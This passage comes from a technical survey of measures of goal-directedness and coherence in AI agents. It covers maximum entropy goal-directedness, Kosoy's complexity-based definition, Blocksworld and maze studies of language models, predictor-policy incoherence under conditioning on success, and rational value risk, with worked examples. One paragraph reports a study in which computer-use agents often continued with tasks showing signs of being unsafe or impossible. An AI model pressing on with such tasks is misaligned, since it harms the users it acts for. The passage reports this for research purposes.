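| Constant: always moves | 1.33 | 0 | 2.5 |
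| Random | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Single-goal | 2.22 | 2.67 | 1.17 |
| Context-dependent, lamp left out of the state | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Context-dependent, lamp included | 4.94 | 7.11 | 1.17 |

The random agent has no score because neither sampling method produces a policy that randomises. If the agent drew one action for each room at the start and kept to it, its average score would be 1. The context-dependent robot also has no score when the observer leaves out the lamp, because the robot then appears to randomise.

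Once the state includes the lamp, the context-dependent robot appears to do better than the single-goal robot, but only because there are now six states. A robot that goes to the Lab whether the lamp is on or off would also score 4.94, 7.11 and 1.17 in the larger environment. The rewards on lamp-on days are independent of those on lamp-off days, so pursuing the same goal on both does not raise the score. This may suit someone who thinks language models can reasonably pursue different goals for different users, but it means the ratio cannot be used to tell whether an agent has one goal or several.

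The scores also grow with the size of the environment. If the lamp had ten settings instead of two, a robot that competently pursued some room under each setting would score about 2,900 with random rewards on transitions, although it would be no more consistent than before. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and dividing by the number of states removes this effect.

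## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a formula, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it acts at random. Unlike the sampling ratio, MEG can score agents that randomise.

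### From a goal to a prediction

A goal predicts nothing until we also say how well the agent pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each of these levels they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. In an MDP, these are softmax policies π_β, with values from the soft Bellman equation. The number β does the same job as α did for the softmax robot, but it can also be negative, and then the policy works against the goal. For an agent with policy π and a utility function U,

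MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here |A| is the number of actions and E_π is the average over the agent's own runs.

In the paper's example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

1. A softmax mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
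2. The best prediction makes this probability 0.8, which requires β = log 2 = 0.69.
3. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69.
5. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that address difficulties in the earlier tests. First, rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate, so shrinking a reward no longer makes every policy look nearly optimal. Second, the score is 0 for a uniformly random policy and reaches its maximum, the sum of log |A| over all decisions, when the agent follows the only optimal policy. Third, the score is 0 for any utility function that the agent cannot affect, so the definition needs no separate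 rule against rewards that depend only on the lamp.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

To find the best β, their algorithm computes the softmax policy for a trial value and compares its average utility with the agent's. If the agent does better, the algorithm raises β, and if the agent does worse, it lowers β. This works because the quality of the prediction has a single peak as β varies, and its slope is

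E_π[U] − E_π_β[U]

When the goal is known, MEG is task performance on another scale. At β = 0 the prediction is no better than guessing for any agent, and from there the slope depends on the agent only through its average utility. Two agents with the same average utility in the same environment therefore have the same MEG, however differently they behave. MEG is zero for an agent that does exactly as well as a random one, and it grows as the agent's average utility moves away from that level in either direction.

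If the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. A second algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. It may not find the utility function with the highest MEG, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers replaced some of an optimal policy's actions with random ones.

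| Share of random actions | MEG, actual reward | MEG, best reward the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the policy becomes more random, but they start at very different values. With no random actions, the optimal policy scores 37.8 for the actual reward, so making 10% of actions random removes over 90% of the score. Since this score depends only on average utility, the drop reflects how much utility random steps lose beside a cliff. When 70% of actions are random, the agent gets about as much utility as a fully random one, and its MEG is almost zero even though it still aims for the goal on the other 30%. The network can probably fit a reward that penalises accidents less and predicts the same behaviour better, which would account for the higher scores in the last column.

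In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy each time. MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The network's score for an unknown reward stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its route better than the goal it had been optimised for. With a one-square goal, however, the network scored 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward. If the network can represent the actual reward, the true maximum is at least 37.8, so the search must have missed that maximum.

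### Which goals to allow

The unknown-goal version is informative only for some classes of utility functions. If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

When a model samples its text, its MEG score can be below the maximum, but it still measures only how predictable the text is, not anything about goals. As in the softmax test, we can always assign values to finished texts that reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, so MEG equals the entropy of random typing minus the entropy of the model's output. If we count two options at each step, the model that wrote the two-item shopping list scores 0.02 out of a possible 1.39. The same network would score 1.39 under greedy decoding.

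The three rooms show the same effect. Suppose the door works, the robot starts in each room equally often, it has two turns, and only the room where it finishes matters. There are four possible sequences of actions, so the maximum score is log 4 = 1.39.

| Agent | Goal of finishing in the Lab | Any values for final rooms | Any values for starting room and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always stays | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
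| Constant: always moves | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-goal | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Context-dependent, lamp left out | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Context-dependent, lamp included | 0.06 | 1.16 | 1.39 |

The middle column comes closest to what most people would want. The single-goal robot scores below the maximum because it can get from the Hall to the Lab on either turn, and the goal does not predict which turn it will use. When the observer leaves out the lamp, the goal that best explains the context-dependent robot is to finish anywhere but the Hall. When the observer includes the lamp, the two robots score the same. Adding more lamp settings would not inflate this score, though it does inflate the sampling ratio.

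The first column shows the problem with ignoring whether an agent works toward a goal or against it. A robot that always goes to the Dock would score 0.42 for the goal of finishing in the Lab, because it reliably avoids the Lab. The context-dependent robot finishes in the Lab half the time but scores only 0.06.

These scores also depend on where the robot starts. If every run began in the Lab, the robot that always stays would get the maximum score for the goal of finishing there. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough. If the observer leaves out the variable that the agent's goal depends on, the score will be misleadingly low.

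However, an observer does not always need to know an agent's most distant aim. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through tomorrow's state of the world, its MEG towards that state is at least as high as its MEG towards the later outcome. For example, if a robot can affect whether a shop opens next month only by stocking a shelf today, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the state of the shelf as towards the opening.

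### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy proposed another way to exclude contrived goals. Her definition allows any utility function but charges for its complexity. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ about the environment and some utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

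C measures complexity, and the divergence from a standard starting distribution ζ₀ measures the complexity of the beliefs. The simplest policy that does as well as π must be at least g more complex than the goal and the beliefs combined.

Suppose the observer rewards an agent for doing exactly what π does. Describing that reward takes about as much information as describing π, so g is close to zero. A reader objected that a short piece of added code can turn such a reward into a policy, so a policy could never be much more complex than its reward. Kosoy answered that this applies only to contrived rewards. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but no equally simple program plays chess well.

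A program that tries every possible line of play is short, though, and would play perfectly given enough time, so Kosoy's C counts running time and memory as well as program length. She later noted that program length alone is enough if the beliefs start from a distribution that no computer can calculate, but that definition is no easier to apply.

Policy simplicity alone cannot define goal-directedness, because the constant agent has the simplest policy of all. Kosoy's definition rightly assigns no goal-directedness to that agent. But in the three rooms it also assigns almost none to the single-goal robot, because a complete list of what to do in each room is very short. Her definition measures how hard a goal is to achieve as well as how reliably the agent pursues it, so a competent agent with an easy task cannot score high.

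### Using a capability and having one

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* starts from the complaint that measures such as MEG equate goal-directedness with task performance. Its researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the result on a task, π₀ acts at random and π_c* is the best policy open to an agent with capabilities c, then

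GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R_π₀] ) / ( E[R_π_c*] − E[R_π₀] )

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its capabilities allow, even if the result was poor. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance.

The difficulty is finding out what the agent could have done. The researchers divide each task into subtasks, test the model on these separately, and simulate an agent that performs each subtask as well within the full task as the model did in the separate tests. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of about 10%.

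1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Add errors drawn from this record to the true heights in the full task, pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note their true combined height.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times to estimate what the model could achieve, and do the same with randomly chosen blocks for the baseline.

Suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of five have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have a combined height of 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm and its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

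In another task, the model is given the blocks' heights and must work out how to make two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it must also build them, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models, running each 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks.

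Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top two used nearly all their ability when planning and building towers, but seemed to use slightly less of it when they had to measure the blocks first. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower.

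GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show how the score differs from performance. They built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build, so they scored lower. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which has capability in the denominator. A model that excels at the subtasks must therefore do better on the full task to get the same score, and overestimating its capability lowers its score further.

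The low scores were not mainly due to models getting worse as the text in front of them grows. When the Gemini models worked through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, they generally did better than on the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not reach the level its measuring skill allowed.

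Interpreting the results in terms of motivation still requires several assumptions. The model must understand how the subtasks fit together, and on three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. It must also try at least as hard on a subtask as on the whole task. Finally, it may have goals from training that compete with careful measurement, such as keeping its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be consistently pursuing brevity.

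Suppose the test robots are assigned the goal of finishing in the Lab after two turns. The single-goal robot scores 1, and the random robot scores 0 if it could have done better. The context-dependent robot finishes in the Lab half the time, compared with a third for a random robot, so it scores (½ − ⅓) / (1 − ⅓) = 0.25. It would score 1 if the assigned goal were to follow the lamp. The robot that always stays scores 0 if it can move. If its motor has jammed, the numerator and denominator are both zero and it has no score, which seems right for a machine that cannot act differently.

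### A language model in a maze

The Blocksworld study estimates capability from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines how the model internally represents its surroundings. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and had six wall densities, from open floor to mazes, with ten grids for each combination of size and density. The model attempted each grid ten times, and the researchers compared its steps with the best routes, found with A*, a standard search algorithm.

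On test grids, the share of optimal steps fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 67% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seems to respond to the task rather than to the layout of the text. The lower share in mazes could mean that the model pursued the goal less firmly there or that it was worse at finding the way, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

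The researchers also put keys in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps led towards the key. This is better evidence of a competing influence than the model's errors in mazes, because removing the door made the task easier. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. In another grid, one of two equally short routes had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, but this alone is not evidence that it was failing to pursue the goal, since both routes were optimal.

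To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls. Simpler linear probes were only 39% accurate in a case where the network probes reached 76%. After the model reasoned about its next step, reconstruction accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting that step rose from 42% to 66%. Guessing the step would give 25%.

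If the model acted on a mistaken map, some of its wrong steps should be optimal on that map. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that faulty beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. The 58% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the wrong steps would be optimal on an unrelated map. That share could be large, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards a given square.

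Overall, the real grid also explained the model's steps better than the reconstructed one, with about 87% of steps optimal compared with 83%. The reconstructed grid did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra position gives a step another chance to count as optimal. Directly altering the activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's steps, but altering all layers at once did. The probes therefore show that information about the grid is present, but not that the model uses it in the form they recover.

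Goals were even harder to separate from ability when parts of the grid were hidden. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and entered known dead ends. The more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The researchers regarded these as failures of capability and left partly hidden grids for later work.

Even if we knew all of a model's abilities, we would still have to decide which goal to test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. Most tasks people give to language model agents have at least one of these problems, unlike a grid task with one marked square.

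### Differences between models and between tasks

In the Blocksworld study, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a lasting difference between them. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two other tests, one of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and one of how many measurements it took when it could stop at any time. But the scores themselves depended on the task, and even the top models came closer to using their full abilities when building than when measuring.

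The agreement between tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the tasks involve the same blocks and several share subtasks. The researchers say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They also left out runs that models failed to finish and models that failed to understand a task. These exclusions mostly affect the weaker models.

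The test also leaves little room for higher scores. A forum post about the study, *GDM paper*, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, and notes that the tasks therefore cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. Nobody appears to have published a replication on models from 2026. The maze study cannot be used to compare models instead, because its full set of tests covers only one model and the differences it reports are all between tasks.

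Studies of related behaviour do find differences between newer models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose which goals to pursue. Each model had its own pattern, which varied little across repeated runs. Most models settled on one solution and exploited it, or performed surprisingly badly, while people explored more and differed more from one another. The study shows that models differ in which goals they choose, but not whether they differ in how fully they use their abilities once they have a goal.

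*Just Do It!?* (2025) measured how often computer-use agents continue with a task despite signs that it is unsafe, unreliable or impossible. The average rate was 81%, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest at 63%. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, carried out the bad action in only about a fifth of cases, but the paper attributes this to limited ability rather than better judgment. Without a separate measure of capability, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was unable to finish a harmful task or chose not to.

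The Blocksworld and maze studies both test how well a model pursues a goal that the experimenter supplies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) looked for signs that models act on their own preferences, and found a consistent gap between measured preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models. The study left out the latest frontier models because of cost. A model can therefore score high for pursuing the goal in its instructions while showing little sign of pursuing its measured preferences.

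## Coherence when the reward is given

If the observer fixes the reward before seeing any behaviour, nobody can justify an agent's choices by inventing a goal to match them. The observer can then test whether each choice fits the agent's later choices. Agents built from predictive models tend to fail this test systematically.

Such an agent starts as a model trained to predict recorded behaviour. For example, a developer might train a model on chess games labelled with their results, then give it the label "White wins" and ask for White's next move. This is called conditioning on success. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in this method called predictor-policy incoherence. The model rates each move by how often it led to a win in the recorded games, where ordinary players chose the later moves. But the conditioned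 model will choose the later moves itself, and it plays better than they did. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) generalises the definition and works out how retraining changes the flaw.

### The mountain race

In Karwowski and Douglas's main example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest path, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches are slower and succeed with probability ¾. The model has learned from runners who chose at random at every fork.

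1. Of the random runners, half of those on the ridge succeeded and three quarters of those in the forest did.
2. The share of successful runners who took the ridge is therefore ½ / (½ + ¾) = 0.4, so the conditioned model takes the ridge with probability 0.4.
3. On the ridge, the conditioned model always takes the right branch, because no successful runner took the other one. Its own chance of success there is 1, not ½.
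4. A model that anticipated this would compare 1 with ¾. If it chose in proportion to these chances, as a softmax policy does here, it would take the ridge with probability 1 / (1 + ¾) = 4/7.

| Policy | Probability of taking the ridge | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Softmax, anticipating its own later choice | 0.571 | 0.893 |
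| Optimal | 1 | 1 |

Conditioning helps overall because it corrects the choice at the second fork, but it moves the first choice in the wrong direction.

The error grows with the number of good choices a plan needs. Douglas and colleagues use a game in which a player plays three cards. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would then always play the other two diamonds. With ten cards, it would start with a diamond in 1 game out of 257.

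A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the recorded players correctly. Douglas and colleagues distinguish this from another problem that scale does not fix, in which the recorded experts knew something missing from the data. For example, a model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell may then treat the guess as evidence, because people who write an author's name usually know it. That model is wrong about a hidden fact, whereas the model in the mountain race is wrong about who will make the next choice.

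### Measuring the mismatch

The 2024 definition measured how much conditioning on success changes a policy by summing the KL divergence between the original and conditioned policies over all states. Suppose a policy sometimes tries every action and conditioning does not change it. Then all actions at the last step must succeed equally often, so the choice there makes no difference, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. A policy that sometimes tries every action can therefore score zero only if it is optimal, so the definition does not separate coherence from optimality.

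The 2026 definition does. It treats the reward r(s, a), which is never positive, as the logarithm of the probability that an action is right, and defines

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V^π(s′) ]

V^π(s) = log E_π[ exp Q^π(s, a) ]

The first average runs over the possible next states and the second over the agent's own actions. In the mountain race, exp Q^π(s, a) is simply the probability of success if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The policy that these numbers recommend is

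π^δ(a | s) ∝ exp( Q^π(s, a) / δ )

where δ is a temperature, and a lower δ favours the better action more strongly. The incoherence of π is the KL divergence of π from π^δ, averaged over the states that π visits and added up over the steps. For the conditioned runner with δ = 1, it is the divergence of (0.4, 0.6) from (4/7, 3/7), which is 0.059. The random runner's incoherence is infinite, because it sometimes enters the chasm and the recommended policy never does.

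One can find a coherent policy by starting from any policy and repeatedly replacing it with its recommendation, as many times as there are steps. The policy's choices at the last step stop changing first, because no later choices affect them, then those at the step before, and so on back to the first step.

A coherent policy can still perform poorly. For example, a cautious runner who would take the wrong branch on the ridge always goes through the forest instead, choosing at random between its branches. Avoiding the ridge is the right choice given that weakness, and the mistake there does not count because the runner never reaches that fork, so the incoherence is zero at every temperature. But the runner succeeds only three quarters of the time. The optimal runner always succeeds, yet has an incoherence of 0.56 at δ = 1 because the recommended policy still takes the forest with probability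 3/7.

### Retraining a model on its own actions

As a remedy, both papers propose letting the conditioned model act, retraining the predictor on the results, and conditioning on success again. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training from human feedback makes models more capable partly because it also uses their own outputs. The table shows what repeated retraining does to the runner.

| Round | Probability of taking the ridge | Probability of success | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
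|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.868 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.886 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.261 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.560 |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that the success rate never falls from one round to the next. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate, which raises the average success rate even if later choices don't change. For the random runner, this step alone raises the average from 0.625 to 0.65, and the better choice on the ridge accounts for the rest of the increase. If the original model gives every action a nonzero probability, the policies converge to an optimal one.

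At a fixed temperature, incoherence falls and then rises, as it did in the random environments that Karwowski and Douglas tested. Retraining makes the policy more and more deterministic, while the recommended policy at δ = 1 remains stochastic. Incoherence goes to zero only if the temperature falls over the rounds.

When the environment involves no chance, two other procedures give the same series of policies. One is to lower the temperature of the reward, which means raising every success probability to the power k before conditioning the original model. This gives the same policy as k rounds of retraining. For k = 2, the forest's ¾ becomes 9/16 and the ridge stays at ½, so the runner takes the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5625) = 0.47, as in the second row.

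The other procedure changes the reward after each round. The new reward for each action is the original reward plus the logarithm of the probability that the conditioned policy gives that action. The procedure then conditions the original model on this new reward. The model now receives a reward at every decision, even if the original reward came only at the end. If one adds the logarithm to the previous round's reward instead, the power doubles with every round.

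When outcomes depend partly on chance, retraining still matches the version that adds to the original reward, but lowering the temperature gives different policies. Karwowski and Douglas give an example in which the first action has a probability of 25/61 after two rounds of retraining and 7/17 at the corresponding temperature. These are almost equal, but the difference can be large. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a 0.9 chance of success, and another is a gamble that leads with equal probability to certain success or certain failure. Retraining compares 0.9ᵏ with 0.5ᵏ and increasingly favours the action with the 0.9 chance. Lowering the temperature treats luck as if the agent could choose it. It compares 0.9ᵏ with ½, because powers of 1 and 0 stay the same, and favours the gamble from k = 7 onwards.

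When a model writes a single answer, the only randomness is in its own choices, so all three procedures agree. A language model agent that searches the web or negotiates with a customer also faces outcomes it does not control, and lowering the temperature could then make it reckless.

### Tests in small environments

Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning and had it play against random opponents. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting 1 and a draw ½, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. The divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. In theory, play should improve steadily, but incoherence is guaranteed to fall only in the limit.

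Karwowski and Douglas generated 140 random environments with between 4 and 122 states and retrained a random policy four times in each. The correlation between return (the expected total reward) and low incoherence averaged 0.978 within an environment and was 0.863 across all the results. They suggest using incoherence to monitor training. However, two quantities that both improve over a few rounds will correlate strongly whether or not one is a good guide to the other, and in the mountain race the relationship reverses in later rounds.

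They also compared incoherence with the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of how hard an environment is for deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed in environments where the actions that look best when later play is random are also the best when later play is optimal. Conditioning on success does little harm in these same environments. The correlation between incoherence and the estimated effective horizon was positive but weak, at 0.244.

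### The criterion in a tree of text

The mountain race is a tree, since no two routes lead to the same place, and a model could run it by writing two words. Every deterministic policy in such a tree passes the earlier criteria, because the observer may choose the values of the finished texts. When the reward is fixed, some policies fail. Of the eight deterministic policies in the race, only the two that take the ridge and then the right branch always choose an action with the highest Q^π. They differ only in their choice in the forest. If unvisited forks don't count, the two versions of the cautious runner also pass.

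This approach requires someone to supply the reward. If the observer may choose it afterwards, every sampled model passes at δ = 1, as in the earlier softmax test. Mathematics problems and programs with tests have an independent reward, but two reasonable people may supply different rewards for an essay or a conversation.

Applying the definition to a language model would also take a lot of computation. At each point in a text, a researcher would have to try each plausible next token, have the model finish the text many times from there, and count the successes. Karwowski and Douglas did not run this test. They recommend starting with models trained on games such as chess, where a researcher can control the training data and calculate the success rates exactly.

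### Rational actions and lost reward

Another line of work takes the best possible later choices as its standard. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value function of the environment in which the agent is deployed. With Q\* as the value of an action followed by optimal play, an action's rational value loss is

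max over a′ of Q\*(s, a′) − Q\*(s, a)

The expected sum of these losses over a run is the policy's expected rational value risk.

They call this view of rationality local because it evaluates each action separately. Its recommendations can be odd for an agent with known weaknesses. At the start of the mountain race, the rational action is to take the ridge, even for the cautious runner, who would then fall into the chasm. The 2026 definition of incoherence counts this runner's choice to avoid the ridge as coherent, while rational value loss is 0.25 for the same choice.

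The total loss over a run, however, is ordinary performance on another scale. The loss at each step is the best value available before the action, minus the sum of the reward received and the best value available afterwards. When we add up the steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the best total reward achievable from the start minus the total that the agent is expected to collect. The conditioned runner loses value only by taking the forest, so its total loss is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is 1 minus its success rate of 0.85.

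Qian and colleagues mainly study how this risk differs between training and deployment. They split the difference into a part caused by changes in the environment and a part caused by imperfect generalisation from limited training. Their bound on the first part grows with the size of the change and, for changes in the effects of actions, with the square of the number of steps.

They tested their predictions on a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. It learned the Taxi task and a cliff-walking task while the environment replaced some of its actions with random ones, and then performed both tasks without this interference. The gap between the two risks grew with the share of replaced actions. A penalty on large network weights reduced the gap from 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in cliff-walking, but two other penalty strengths made almost no difference in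 cliff-walking. A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is rational, since an agent that does equally badly in both settings has no gap.

### The four test agents

To try both measures on the four agents, suppose the door in the three rooms works, the robot starts in each room equally often, and it has two turns. Finishing in the Lab succeeds with probability 0.9 and finishing elsewhere with probability 0.1. (With probabilities of 1 and 0, most of the incoherence scores would be infinite.)

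| Agent | Probability of success | Rational value risk | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always stays | 0.37 | 0.53 | 2.07 |
| Constant: always moves | 0.37 | 0.53 | 2.07 |
| Random | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Single-goal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Context-dependent, reward for the Lab | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Context-dependent, reward follows the lamp | 0.90 | 0 | 0.41 |

Rational value risk cannot distinguish the first three agents, because they perform equally well. Incoherence can, but it rates the random robot as much more coherent than the constant ones, because KL divergence penalises certainty in a bad action far more than spreading probability across actions.

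The single-goal robot also scores above zero. One reason is that it does not choose at random between tied options, which also made it fail Wentworth's strict rule. Another is that the recommended policy at δ = 1 includes some deliberate errors. Lowering the temperature δ to ½ reduces the single-goal robot's score to 0.25 and raises the random robot's to 1.65, so the temperature largely determines how clearly the measure separates the two.

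The context-dependent robot's result depends entirely on which reward the observer supplies.

### Results for language models

Qian and He (2026) extended rational value risk to language models in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*. They define this risk as the expected utility of the best possible answering strategy minus that of the model's own answers. They aim to distinguish having learned the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones.

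On tasks with checkable answers, they give each correct answer the highest possible utility, 1, so the risk is the share of wrong answers. They sampled 64 answers per question from open-weight models on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and recent competition problems (MathArena).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.997 |
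| Tülu-3-8B | 0.139 | 0.342 | 0.602 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.251 | 0.913 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.270 | 0.885 |

Newer models did better on MathArena. Risk was 0.414 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.510 for GPT-5.2. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the order of these three is uncertain. The study's standard setting cut answers off after 1,024 tokens. If that limit also applied to these models, some of the failures may be unfinished solutions.

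The measure clearly separates these models, but only because they differ in accuracy. It gives the same score to a model that cannot solve a competition problem and one that could solve it but doesn't. The figures therefore do not support Qian and He's interpretation of the remaining risk as irrationality that persists after training in the right values. The Blocksworld study of goal-directedness tried to distinguish these two cases by estimating each model's capabilities, whereas this measure compares every model with a perfect answer.

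Conversations have no correct answer, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the standard and had other models judge the answers. The measured risk depended heavily on the judge. On the AlpacaEval instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had a risk of 0.402 with an external judge and 0.122 when it judged the answers itself. Qwen2.5-72B, also acting as its own judge, had a risk of −0.002, which is slightly better than the standard that was assumed to be rational, but within the margin of error.

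Training lowered the risk substantially on easier tasks. For Tülu-3-8B on MATH, the risk was 0.724 after the model had learned to imitate good answers, 0.361 after DPO, and 0.342 after further training on problems with checkable answers. On MathArena, it stayed at about 0.99 at every stage. Allowing more reasoning also lowered the risk, with diminishing returns. On GSM8K, Tülu-3-8B's risk fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048.

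The best evidence that the models' errors are not due only to inability comes from voting, where the model answers a question several times and submits its most common answer. On MATH, the risk fell from 0.451 with 2 votes to 0.212 with 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.094 to 0.039 for Qwen2.5-7B. This means that on many of the questions these models sometimes got wrong, their most common answer was correct. Voting helped much less on MathArena, where the smaller models' samples rarely included the correct answer.

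## Incoherence as variation between repeated attempts

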